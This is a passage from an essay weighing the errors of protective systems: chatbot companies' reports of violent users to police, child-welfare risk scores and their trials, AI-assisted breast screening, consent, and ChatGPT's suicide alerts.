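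The other three cases are unresolved, and a conviction might not resolve them. Deputies arrested the Florida woman after she told Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office and, the following night, that she had a new gun. She is charged with making a written threat, so a jury could convict her without deciding whether she would have fired a shot. Even the Florida man's guilty plea proves only that he stalked and threatened his former girlfriend, not that he would have killed her. The Brazilian farmer's denial isn't enough to count him as a false positive either.

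Two of the three cases that Anthropic reported involved threats to its own staff. The company is entitled to protect them, and such threats can be real, but people tend to take threats to themselves more seriously than threats to others. Anthropic has not published a threshold against which anyone could check its decisions, and *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) criticises this omission. A simple safeguard would be to ask reviewers whether they would report the same message if the user had named a different company.

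Companies and police may also be slow to act on these warnings. According to Brinsa, the user who threatened Anthropic's chief executive wrote on a Friday afternoon, and the company told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. In South Korea, more than a week passed between the threat and the visit. An attacker who was about to act would have had plenty of time to do so. Such delays reduce the harm a correct report prevents but not the harm a wrong one does, so they raise the threshold at which reporting is worthwhile.

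### More than 200 reports, and no error rate

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to the authorities between July and September 2026. In the same period it said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, so it reported about one user in every six million.

This is a tiny share, but it does not show whether the company reports too few people or too many. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime put the world's homicide rate in 2021 at 5.8 per 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's users killed people at a tenth of that rate, they would commit about 1,700 homicides every three months. Most killers probably never mention their plans to a chatbot, so OpenAI may have caught nearly all the cases it could see, or very few. All 200 reports could be right, or most could resemble the South Korean one.

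OpenAI says its reports are disrupting violent plots. According to Rijo, it supported the claim by linking to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two stories chosen by the company are very weak evidence about its other reports, and in one of them the accused man denies the plot.

The company already publishes better figures on information that the police request from it. In the second half of 2025 it received ten emergency requests for user data and disclosed data in response to one, according to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. It received 28 more in the first half of 2026. To judge its own reports, outsiders would need similar detail:

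- the number of accounts the detectors flagged, and the number that staff read
- the number of users reported, by country and type of threat
- what the police found in each case, such as a weapon and a plan, a threat with no preparation, or a joke
- how many users whom reviewers decided not to report were later arrested for violence

The third figure would give the positive predictive value. Outcomes for 200 typical reports would be enough to estimate it to within about seven percentage points, so OpenAI could learn a lot from a single quarter. The fourth figure would reveal missed cases like Tumbler Ridge, but not dangerous users whom the detectors never flagged. To find those users, somebody would have to check whether people arrested for violence had accounts.

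OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 covering July to December 2026, but Rijo notes that the company will itself decide which findings are meaningful. The report will be most useful if it includes what the police found.

### The old threshold and the new one

The doctrine of doing and allowing gives the old threshold some support. A company should not send armed police to someone's home on a hunch, because most people who write about violence never commit any and a police visit can go badly wrong. Van Dort notes that OpenAI itself raised this danger and that officers may startle people and escalate a harmless situation.

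This support is limited, however. If harming counts ten times as much as allowing harm, and a report has an even chance of helping, the threshold for reporting a threat to eight people is 11%. "Credible and imminent planning" seems to require much stronger evidence. To defend a threshold above 50%, OpenAI would have to weigh harming nearly a hundred times as heavily as allowing harm, or show that the police can seldom use its reports.

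The requirement that harm be imminent is the weakest part of the old standard. It makes sense in the law of self-defence, where people should use force only when no gentler option remains. But a report uses no force, and an early one gives the police more of these gentler options, such as talking to the family or delaying the return of guns. Waiting also makes sense only for someone who can keep watching, and OpenAI had closed the account.

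OpenAI can cite American law in its defence, but the law probably allowed it to report the account in 2025. Van Dort explains that a provider may voluntarily disclose a user's messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an "emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. A cautious lawyer could read that as a reason to wait until an attack is imminent. But O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now report the same account, and did not suggest that the law had changed.

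Hindsight is a poor argument for the new threshold. The warning looks far clearer now that everybody knows which account belonged to a killer than it did in June 2025, when reviewers had to compare that account with others that looked similar. If causing harm and allowing it count equally, and a report has an even chance of preventing eight deaths, reporting all such users does more good than harm only if at least one in 81 would otherwise carry out an attack. OpenAI can count the users who wrote similar things that year and were never reported.

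Some of the evidence doesn't depend on hindsight. Several employees recommended calling the police at the time, and the province alleges that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled them. According to Bot Mutiny, the lawsuit relies on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. If the allegation is true, people with relevant experience thought the danger was serious enough to report before anyone knew the outcome. That would count heavily against the decision not to call the police, unless the same employees had also wanted to report hundreds of users who turned out to be harmless.

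The man in the South Korean case named a target and a means of attack but was joking, while the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who killed eight people, revealed no imminent plan on OpenAI's account. Explicit details are therefore an unreliable sign of danger, and OpenAI's new approach is right to stop treating them as essential. But reviewers must now rely more on their own judgement. The South Korean case shows the danger of this, and so far nobody outside the company can tell how good that judgement is.

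Van Dort would take the hardest decisions away from companies by requiring them to send serious threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide which ones the police should see. The European Union already requires online platforms to report suspected threats to life. Fining companies only for failing to report would push them to report far too much, so the tipline would need enough staff to reject most of the reports. Because the experts would see cases from every company, they would also get a better sense of what an ordinary angry message looks like.

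OpenAI could compare its two thresholds without waiting for such a body. It could give outside experts the conversations of everyone it banned for violent content in 2025 and ask them to apply each threshold without knowing what happened afterwards. Police records would then show how many more dangerous people the new threshold would have identified, and how many more harmless people the police would have visited.

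## Do risk scores protect some at the expense of others?

Child protection agencies face much the same choice as a chatbot company with a worrying conversation, but far more often. American agencies handle about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect, and their staff have minutes to decide which families to visit. They miss many dangers. Grimon and Mills (2026) calculated in *Better Together?* that most California children whose maltreatment was first confirmed between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Many agencies now give their staff a risk score, and a few have let researchers randomize who sees it, so the evidence is much better than for reports to the police.

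### From public records to a number

Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand built the score that Grimon and Mills studied, for a large county in Colorado. They started with about 500,000 records of children whom someone had reported between 2010 and 2014. Each record held several hundred facts, such as earlier reports about anyone in the household, and showed whether the agency had put the child in foster care within two years. The model multiplies each fact *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and turns the sum *z* into a probability:

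probability of removal = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

The developers chose the weights with LASSO, a method that penalises large weights and drops facts of little predictive value. Staff see a score from 1 to 20. A child who scores 1 has less than a 0.5% chance of removal from home within two years, and a child who scores 15 has a 14% chance. A child who scores 20 has a 48% chance, so slightly more than half of the children with the top score are not removed in that time.

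The model does not use the caller's new allegation, because the text of new calls never reaches the computers that calculate the score. It also predicts whether a child will be removed from home, not whether the child is being abused. The developers chose removal because it is one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in an agency's own files, but it is still the agency's decision. COMPAS had the same weakness, since it predicted rearrest rather than crime. In ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, Sarah Morris, a Denver lawyer who works with a state office for parents in these cases, calls the result a feedback loop. If caseworkers have removed some families' children too readily, the model will learn to predict more such removals.

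Morris is right about what the score predicts, but the score also contains information about danger. Grimon and Mills compared the scores with hospital records that the developers had never seen. Children with higher scores went to hospital more often for injuries and other conditions that doctors associate with maltreatment, and this held across racial groups, sexes and income levels.

In the Colorado county, a team of about five social workers hears the allegation read aloud, then looks up the score of each child in the household. The team talks until everyone agrees on whether to send an investigator, and it sends one for about 30% of reports. State law sometimes determines whether to investigate, regardless of the score. The team must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and should not investigate an allegation that would not amount to abuse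 or neglect even if true, however high the child's score. Investigators who visit the home do not get the score.

### Fewer injuries without more visits

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in this county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. They assigned whole households at random, so siblings were in the same group, and families kept their assignment if they were reported again. Teams could see the score for roughly half of the families, and they recorded it in at least 73% of those cases. The table shows what happened to the children from 30 days after the first report.

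| Per 1,000 children | Without the score | With the score | Chance of a difference this large if the score had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions with an injury | 166 | 132 | 7% |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admissions | 543 | 474 | 11% |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 79 | 45 | 6% |
| Admissions with a doctor's diagnosis of maltreatment | 12 | 10 | 59% |
| Children in the worst 1% for all harms combined | 15 | 6 | 0.4% |

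Injury admissions fell by 21%, or 34 for every 1,000 children, though the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just statistically significant, but Grimon and Mills had not planned the index or the comparison in the last row in advance. However, all six kinds of visit became less common. A fault stopped the team from seeing the scores of 11% of the children who were meant to have one, and those children did no better than the children without scores. The scores probably prevented some injuries, but how many is uncertain.

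The teams achieved this by sending investigators to more of the children who were being harmed and to fewer who were not. They did not visit more families overall, or even more of the children with high scores. Their notes suggest they did it by spending more of the discussion on who lived in the home and what had changed recently, since the score already summarized the family's history. Grimon and Mills also estimated that a team with the score does better than the score would alone. Their trial is therefore good evidence for giving a score to people who have information the model lacks, but it provides no evidence for basing decisions on the score alone.

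Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a child of another race. With the tool, the gap nearly disappeared. But this result rests on very few Black children. There were only 170, and some of the groups in this comparison had little more than 20. An earlier version of the paper reported strong evidence that the score had narrowed the gap in harm between disadvantaged children and others. Grimon and Mills later traced that result to an error in their use of statistics software. Their current estimates still suggest a narrower gap but are also consistent with no change.

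Removals matter most to the families in this dispute, but the trial could show very little about them. The county removed about 2% of the children, so if the score had changed removals by 15%, the trial would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

### When a high score prompts action

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used a similar score since August 2016, but theirs also comes with a recommendation. The county investigates the highest-scoring reports by default, unless a supervisor overrides this. It must investigate every report that meets the state's legal definition of abuse, so the score affects only the remaining reports, most of which allege neglect. Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population, but more than half of the reports involve a Black child.

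*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) used records from 2010 to 2020 to compare reports from before and after the county introduced the tool. All the racial gaps it measured became smaller.

| How much likelier for a Black child than a white child | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 11 percentage points | about 8 |
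| Investigation, for children with equal scores | 6 percentage points | about 3 |
| Removal within three months | about 3.5 percentage points | about 2 |

Other changes in the county over those years might have narrowed the gaps. To check this for removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports as a comparison group, because the county investigated these both before and after 2016 whatever the score, and they found a similar result. ABA Journal reports that two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, created the tool, so the analysis would be worth repeating by someone unconnected with it.

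Most of the narrowing came from children with high scores, for whom the default applies. This makes sense, because a default leaves staff less room to treat similar families differently. People who decide without a score are often biased too. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research finding that in Michigan, calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

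They also report that false positives and false negatives both became less common, for Black and white children alike. But they had to define an error by whether the county later removed the child, not by what was happening in the home. A visit therefore counts as correct even if the investigator wrongly takes a child from a harmless family, and a decision not to visit counts as correct even if the child suffers abuse but never enters foster care. The finding shows that call screeners got better at anticipating which children their colleagues would remove. The screeners probably got better at finding danger as well, but this measure cannot count needless removals as errors.

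*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a second randomised trial, which avoids the problem of other changes over time. The trial covered 4,752 reports over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for other children. There were fewer later reports that the highest-risk children had been maltreated. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

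The drop in later reports is encouraging because services can make a home safer, but needless placements would also reduce reports, since a child in foster care is no longer at home for a neighbour or teacher to worry about. Hospital records, like those from Colorado, would be a better test of whether the children were safer. Staff in the two trials also responded to the scores quite differently. In Colorado they changed whom they visited without favouring high scorers, while in Northampton they acted more forcefully on the highest scores.

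### More than a million investigations

Results from a trial in one county may not apply in another. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) matched more than a million investigations from before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted risk scores. Staff used the scores during investigations to help decide whether to confirm maltreatment. The most common tool flags a child if it estimates a more than 50% chance of another confirmed finding within a year. A caseworker then goes through the evidence again, and a supervisor independently reviews the file.

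After the counties adopted these tools, confirmed findings of maltreatment fell by around 1% overall. They fell among Black and Hispanic children and among low-risk children, did not change significantly among white children, and rose among high-risk children, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance. Children were no less likely than before to have another confirmed finding later. The effects varied by county.

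A confirmed finding is a caseworker's conclusion, which may be wrong. Fewer findings among Black children could mean that caseworkers wrongly blamed fewer parents or that they missed more abuse. Eiermann does not say which. If they had missed much more abuse, confirmed findings might have risen later, but there is no sign that this happened on average. The figures for poor children are more worrying. More of them went through the consequences of a confirmed finding, which range from counselling to permanently losing their parents, and the study gives no reason to think that this made them safer. An average across all children could hide some benefit to the poorest, but an agency that claims such a benefit should have to provide evidence for it.

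Eiermann also cites an estimate that investigators cause 81% of the unwarranted racial gap in foster care placements and call screeners cause 19%. Even a perfectly fair score for screening calls would leave most of that gap in place.

### The Hackneys

Andrew and Lauren Hackney live near Pittsburgh, and both have intellectual disabilities. In October 2021, when their seven-month-old daughter was refusing her bottle, they took her to a paediatrician and then to hospital, where doctors treated her for dehydration and malnutrition. On 10 November the state's child abuse hotline sent the county a report describing the disabilities of both parents and an aunt, and saying that they did not seem to understand how often the baby needed to eat. Eight days later the county took the baby into foster care.

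The parents sued the county and several of its staff in February 2024. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) reports their allegations that the county acted solely because of their disabilities, misled the family court and withheld services that might have helped them. They also say a caseworker wrongly wrote that the baby ate two or three times a day, when the actual number was six to nine. The county does not comment on pending litigation. According to WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter*, the foster parents had already adopted the girl by the time of the lawsuit, but Ward reported that the hearing on permanent custody was still to come.

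By April 2026 a federal judge had refused to dismiss the case, according to NCCPR (2026), a group that campaigns against needless removals. At that stage a judge normally assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling lets the parents try to prove that the county discriminated, but it doesn't establish that it did.

The risk score's role is even less certain. Robin Frank, a lawyer for the family, told ABA Journal that when the parents asked a caseworker how to get their daughter back, the caseworker replied, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." No court has ruled on whether this happened, and nobody has published the family's score. Even a high score may have changed nothing, because a report about a malnourished baby in hospital would probably have led to an investigation anyway. But if the caseworker did say it, someone was using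 the score to justify not returning a child, when it was designed for deciding whether to visit a family.

Frank also filed a complaint with the US Department of Justice and says the department opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment, and NCCPR doubts the investigation is still going on.

### Whose records count against them

Associated Press' *potential bias in child welfare algorithm* found that some of the most influential child welfare tools flag whether parents have disabilities. Putnam-Hornstein told ABA Journal that the tools use information on parents' mental health and substance use, and that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper or on a computer, that ignored them. She added that the score is advisory and only one part of a wider review.

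Her reply is partly reasonable, since a parent's untreated addiction can endanger a baby. Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, objects that American law forbids public bodies to use criteria that single out disabled people. A caseworker who considers a father's disability can also watch him feed his daughter, while a model can only use what happened to other families with similar records, including any who lost their children because an earlier caseworker assumed the worst. The Colorado developers left disability out of their model, and its predictions were still slightly more accurate than those of the Allegheny tool, so including disability may not be necessary.

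The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) audited the Allegheny tool. They concluded that its designers had in effect made policy through technical choices, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups. The groups criticised the tool for assigning "risk by association", collecting too much data, and giving families no way to amend their past records. They also noted that behavioural health records often reveal a disability.

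Grimon and Mills write that most of the Colorado model's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. A child's score can therefore rise because of something a relative did years ago. A malicious or mistaken report can also raise the score that staff see when the next report arrives, even if the first one came to nothing.

An audit of this kind can show which families a tool is likely to burden, but not how many it harmed. The trials estimate how children fared on average, but a tool can make children safer on average while relying on information that an agency has no right to use.

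### One family and the average

Suppose a county investigates 300 of every 1,000 reported children, with or without a risk score, and the score leads staff to make 50 of those visits to different children. These figures are invented, but the total number of visits also stayed the same in Colorado.

| | In danger | Not in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 children who get a visit only because of the score | 12 | 38 |
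| 50 children who lose a visit because of the score | 3 | 47 |

The county now misses nine fewer children in danger and makes nine fewer needless visits, so both kinds of error have fallen, as they did in Allegheny County. But investigators now visit 38 harmless families they would otherwise have left alone, and they miss three children in danger whom they would have visited without the score. A trial would detect both net improvements, but it could not identify or even count the 38 families and three children, because nobody can observe the same family both with and without a score.

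So the county can't answer a family that says it is one of the 38 by citing averages. But being one of the 38 doesn't prove that the county wronged the family. If the score was high because the child had recently been in hospital with unexplained fractures, the visit was reasonable even though the parents turned out to be innocent. If it was high because the mother has a learning disability that doesn't affect her care of the child, the family has a much stronger complaint. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to know the score, what raised it, and what the staff would have done without it. Parents can seldom find this out. Anjana Samant, a lawyer at the ACLU, told ABA Journal that the organisation knew of no agency that discloses scores to the families it investigates.

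The same is true of a family the county wronged. The Hackneys could prove discrimination without showing that the tool played any part in it, and we would then learn very little from their case about whether the tool does more good than harm.

### The child is on both sides

A wrong removal can harm the child as well as the parents, though people often describe these cases as a conflict between children's safety and parents' rights. As in breast screening, both errors can harm the same person, but a baby can't decide whether to take the test. NCCPR cites Patty Chin, who entered foster care in Hawaii at the age of ten because, she says, the state mistook her mother's poverty for a threat. She spent more than six years there, moved between half a dozen homes and a shelter, and was sexually abused in one of the homes. Her account doesn't involve a risk score, but it shows that a removal can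 expose a child to the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

Under the threshold rule, visiting a family and removing a child require different probabilities of danger. Suppose leaving a child in serious danger is ten times as bad as a needless visit. The county should then visit whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If a needless removal is as bad as leaving a child in danger, the county should remove a child only when that probability exceeds 50%. Even if we treated the score as a direct estimate of danger, a child who scores 15 would qualify for a visit, but no score would be enough for a removal, since the highest score, 20, means a probability of only 48%. To justify a removal, an investigator needs to find evidence in the home, and shouldn't count the score again after it helped prompt the visit.

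Someone who thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it will want a removal threshold above 50%. That argument is weaker here than for a wrongful police report, because the county acts for the sake of the child who may suffer from its mistake. It still applies in full to the parents, who lose a child to protect someone other than themselves.

### What the four views imply

For those who want the least total harm, the Colorado trial's result is close to ideal, since fewer children got hurt and the number of families visited didn't rise. The Northampton results are harder to judge, because the benefits came with more foster care. If a needless removal is as bad as a missed danger, the extra placements were worthwhile only if more than half of them took a child out of real danger. We can't tell from a fall in later reports whether that many did.

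An ex ante contractualist asks whether each child's prospects improved. In Colorado, estimated prospects improved for all children, and more for girls and for Black, Hispanic and poor children, so the county could plausibly defend the score to all of them. That defence fails if the county can predict who will bear the errors. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 children in the invented county have a disabled parent, and that they account for 30 of the 38 new needless visits. Each has a 30% risk of such a visit and a 0.9 percentage point better chance of protection. That might still be acceptable, because a visit is a small harm next to serious abuse. But if one in ten of those visits ended in a needless removal, each of these children would face a 3% risk of needlessly losing their parents, more than three times the improvement in their protection. The county would then have to repair the score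 or stop using it.

Ex post contractualists would look first at the children who suffer most. In Colorado, the share of children in the worst 1% for harm fell from 15 to 6 per 1,000. For contractualists, this may be the most important result in any of these studies, though it needs confirming in a trial that plans the comparison in advance. They would give equal attention to a child who grows up apart from parents who did nothing wrong. That harm is also grave, so under limited aggregation it matters how many children suffer each, but nobody has counted the needless removals.

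On the fourth view, the findings on race are mostly reassuring. Three of the studies found smaller racial gaps or fewer findings against minority families, and the Northampton trial found no sign that gaps had widened. But an agency can pass every comparison by race and still put extra burdens on poor families, as Eiermann's results suggest, or on disabled parents, whom those comparisons don't identify. Jorgensen might still let a county count a parent's disability if families with disabled parents gained more from the score than they lost, but the county would have to measure those families' outcomes separately to show that they did.

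All four views depend on an estimate of how often agencies remove children who were safe at home. The studies can't provide that estimate as long as they treat removal as proof of danger. Outside reviewers could produce it by reading the files of removed children without seeing the scores. The Colorado county removed fewer than 100 of the children in the trial, so a small group could read every file.

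## Can people consent to the errors?

A baby cannot agree to a risk score, and parents under investigation usually cannot refuse one. A woman who is wrongly called back after a breast scan chose to have the scan, so she has a weaker complaint than someone who never had a choice. Consent might therefore settle some disputes about who should bear a protective system's errors, but people use the word to mean several different things.

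Actual consent is agreement by someone who understands the risk and could refuse without losing much. It can make it permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong, as when a surgeon cuts into a patient. The patient's consent covers only the risks she knew about, so she can still complain if the surgeon was careless. A system meant to find people who plan to hurt others can't rely on consent, because those people would be the most likely to refuse.

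Accepting terms of service looks like actual consent but is rarely informed. In 2016 Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child in exchange for access. Such terms can justify measures that any user would expect, like closing an account that breaks the rules, but they are a poor justification for sending the police to someone's home.

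Hypothetical consent is what people would have agreed to if asked. The standard objection comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wrote in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before you learned that it was valuable, that doesn't entitle anyone to make you sell it at that price on Wednesday. Dworkin allowed that your reasons for agreeing might also be reasons to think an arrangement fair, but then those reasons justify it and the hypothetical agreement adds nothing. An operator may tell a wrongly flagged man that the system improved his prospects, as an ex ante contractualist would, but shouldn't tell him that he in effect agreed to it.

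Hypothetical consent is more useful when nobody can ask the person affected, as when doctors operate on an unconscious patient. An operator that could have asked its users but chose not to can't rely on hypothetical consent.

People can also consent collectively, through law. A legislature decides for everyone, which is why people who voted against a tax still have to pay it. Law can therefore cover both dangerous people and strangers who never use the product. David Hume doubted that this was consent. In 1748 he compared the citizen to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. If Hume was right, a law's authority over those who oppose it has to come from something else, such as open debate, equal votes and the chance to repeal it, none of which supports a threshold that a company sets for itself.

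### Breast screening with AI

Breast screening is the easiest case for consent, because the clinic invites the woman and she stands to benefit from the test as well as suffer from its errors. The best evidence on what AI adds comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

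The table combines the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, with earlier counts from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
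| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later, before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |

AI helped radiologists find more cancers without more false alarms, and it cut the number of readings by 44%. The rate of cancers between screenings was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher.

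The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found later. Many of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and those women may have benefited from earlier treatment. Some of the 65 may be overdiagnoses, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm. These count as successes in the detection rate. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, which is very unlikely, the AI group's detection rate would be about 77% without them.

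Concern about overdiagnosis centres on in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began. Screening found 68 of them in the AI group and 45 in the other group. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* points out that the extra detections did not lead to fewer in situ cancers later. This is weak evidence of overdiagnosis, because in situ cancers seldom cause symptoms and few would have been found between screenings anyway. Hernström and colleagues report that about half of the extra in situ cancers were of the most aggressive grade and that the number of the least aggressive grade did not rise, which is also reassuring.

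*Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition* (Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues, 2025) simulated screening in the Netherlands and estimated that about one in five in situ cancers of the milk ducts is overdiagnosed. Other definitions of overdiagnosis gave figures from 18% to 94%. If we apply that range to the 23 extra in situ cancers in Sweden, between 4 and 22 women out of 53,000 had treatment they did not need. The true number could be higher, since some invasive cancers are also harmless.

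Nobody can identify these women, even afterwards. Doctors treat nearly every cancer they find, so they can't observe what it would have done untreated. When a woman is well ten years after surgery, either the screening saved her or she never needed the operation, and she will probably be grateful either way. Unlike a man wrongly reported to the police, who can complain when he learns of the mistake, an overdiagnosed woman never finds out. Her only real chance to object is before the scan, so what the clinic tells her then matters a great deal.

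Understanding Uncertainty's *A visualisation of the information in NHS Breast Cancer Screening leaflet* applies figures from an older leaflet by Britain's National Health Service (NHS) to 200 women. If they attend screening every three years from age 50 to 70, then 15 are diagnosed with breast cancer and 3 die of it. If they never attend, 12 are diagnosed and 4 die. Screening therefore saves one life and leads to three needless treatments, or about one needless treatment for every 67 women. A later estimate, described in AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, is much lower, at about 1 in 150 women who attend every screening, or 1 in 380 after adjusting for differences between women who attend and women who don't.

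In its current leaflet for England, the NHS calls overdiagnosis the main risk of screening but gives no figure for it, though it does say that 4 women in 100 need further tests and that 1 of those 4 has cancer. Uncertainty about the rate of overdiagnosis may explain the omission, but a range would be more useful to women than no figure. Overdiagnosis also needs careful explanation. In a survey of about 2,200 women reported in Cancer Research UK's *Some women still don't understand 'overdiagnosis' risk in breast screening* (2014), only 64% felt they fully understood the information on it.

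Women in both Sweden and Britain have been able to refuse the AI. The Swedish researchers described the trial in invitation letters and text messages, and women who objected could say so at the clinic. Only 172 of 106,106 did, or about 1 in 600. Few women may have minded, or some may not have read the letter, since women were enrolled unless they objected. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the ethics authority had waived written consent and that the women did not know whether AI had been used on their own scans.

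Britain's EDITH trial plans to include 660,000 women and also relies on opting out. A woman can phone, email or tell the staff at her appointment, and two human experts will then read her scan without AI. That makes refusal easy, but a woman who has already opted out of sharing her health records for research may still have AI used on her scan unless she separately tells the screening centre. EDITH's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) lists "increased cancer findings" as a possible benefit and extra recalls, anxiety and radiation as risks, but it leaves out overdiagnosis, so a woman can't tell from it that some of the extra findings could harm her.

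Agreeing to AI that assists a radiologist is different from agreeing to AI that works alone. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* reviews surveys in which Swedish women strongly supported both, while women in Britain, the Netherlands and Italy were less willing to let AI work independently. If a screening service later removes the human reader, it should ask women for their consent again.

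On the whole, women who accept AI screening have consented to the risk of a false alarm, which clinics explain fairly well. Their consent to overdiagnosis is much weaker. Screening services could strengthen it at little cost by explaining overdiagnosis in the invitation letters they already send.

### Alerts about suicide

More than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). As in breast screening, the person the system flags is also the person it is meant to protect. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. It is difficult to decide when to ask for consent, because the beliefs that make someone need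 help may also lead them to refuse it.

One answer is to send the police to do a welfare check without asking the person first. The evidence that this saves lives is mostly indirect. In 1978 the psychologist Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. So interrupting a suicide attempt can prevent suicide in the long term, but these people were already at the bridge, whereas most people who mention suicide to a chatbot are not about to act. Facebook said in 2018 that its detection tools had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in a year. It did not publish what happened to them, so we can learn little from the figure about whether the interventions helped, and the same is true of OpenAI's count of reports to the police.

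The harms are easier to document. *The Washington Post* counted 178 people whom American police shot dead between 2019 and 2021 after being called to help them. We can't calculate the risk per visit without a count of all such calls. It is probably very small, but if a company sent officers to 1% of the million people in NPR's estimate, they would make 10,000 visits a week.

A visit can also end in a locked ward. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy studied involuntary psychiatric admissions in Allegheny County in 2025, looking at patients whom some doctors would have admitted and others would have sent home. For these patients, admission roughly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. That result doesn't apply to people whom every doctor would admit. It does suggest that forced help can harm the people a detector is least sure about, and a chatbot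 company will have many of those. (Suicide models also miss some groups far more often than others, as Coley's study found.)

Asking for consent during a crisis often works. In 2016 Madelyn Gould and colleagues reported on 491 calls to the American suicide helpline from people at imminent risk. Counsellors persuaded the callers to cooperate in about three-quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without their cooperation in about a quarter. These callers had chosen to ring a helpline, so they were probably more willing to accept help than a chatbot user who has told nobody else. Even so, a company should try to get the user's agreement before it overrides their wishes.

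OpenAI now lets adults agree, before any crisis, to have someone contacted if they seem to be in danger. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the scheme. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then aim to review the case within an hour. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message explaining that self-harm came up and asking them to check in, without including any of the conversation.

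OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) confirms that parents of teenagers with linked accounts also receive alerts. In August 2025, however, the company said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, although it did refer threats against other people.

A message to a friend does far less harm than a police visit, so it needs less evidence. If the message is justified at a 1% chance of real danger, the threshold rule would require a chance of about 9% for a police visit that does ten times as much harm and helps equally often. Choosing the friend beforehand should also reduce the harm of a false alarm, because the user knows who will hear about it and can leave out a violent partner or a gossiping colleague.

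People who have been suicidal seem to like the idea. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that focus groups from her organisation's peer support programme, made up of people who have had suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt, wanted to set up a contact in advance, "while they were thinking clearly". Asking them is better than guessing what a person in crisis would agree to, because they know what one is like. But they had already opened up to others, and Lockman expects people who have never told anyone to be more reluctant.

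The arrangement resembles a Ulysses contract, in which psychiatric patients ask in advance for treatment they expect to refuse when they become ill. But OpenAI's version is not binding, because users can remove their contact at any time, presumably even in the minutes after the warning. This protects someone whose contact turns out to be a bad choice, but it also lets a determined person cancel the alert. OpenAI could let users choose in advance whether a removal takes effect immediately or after a day.

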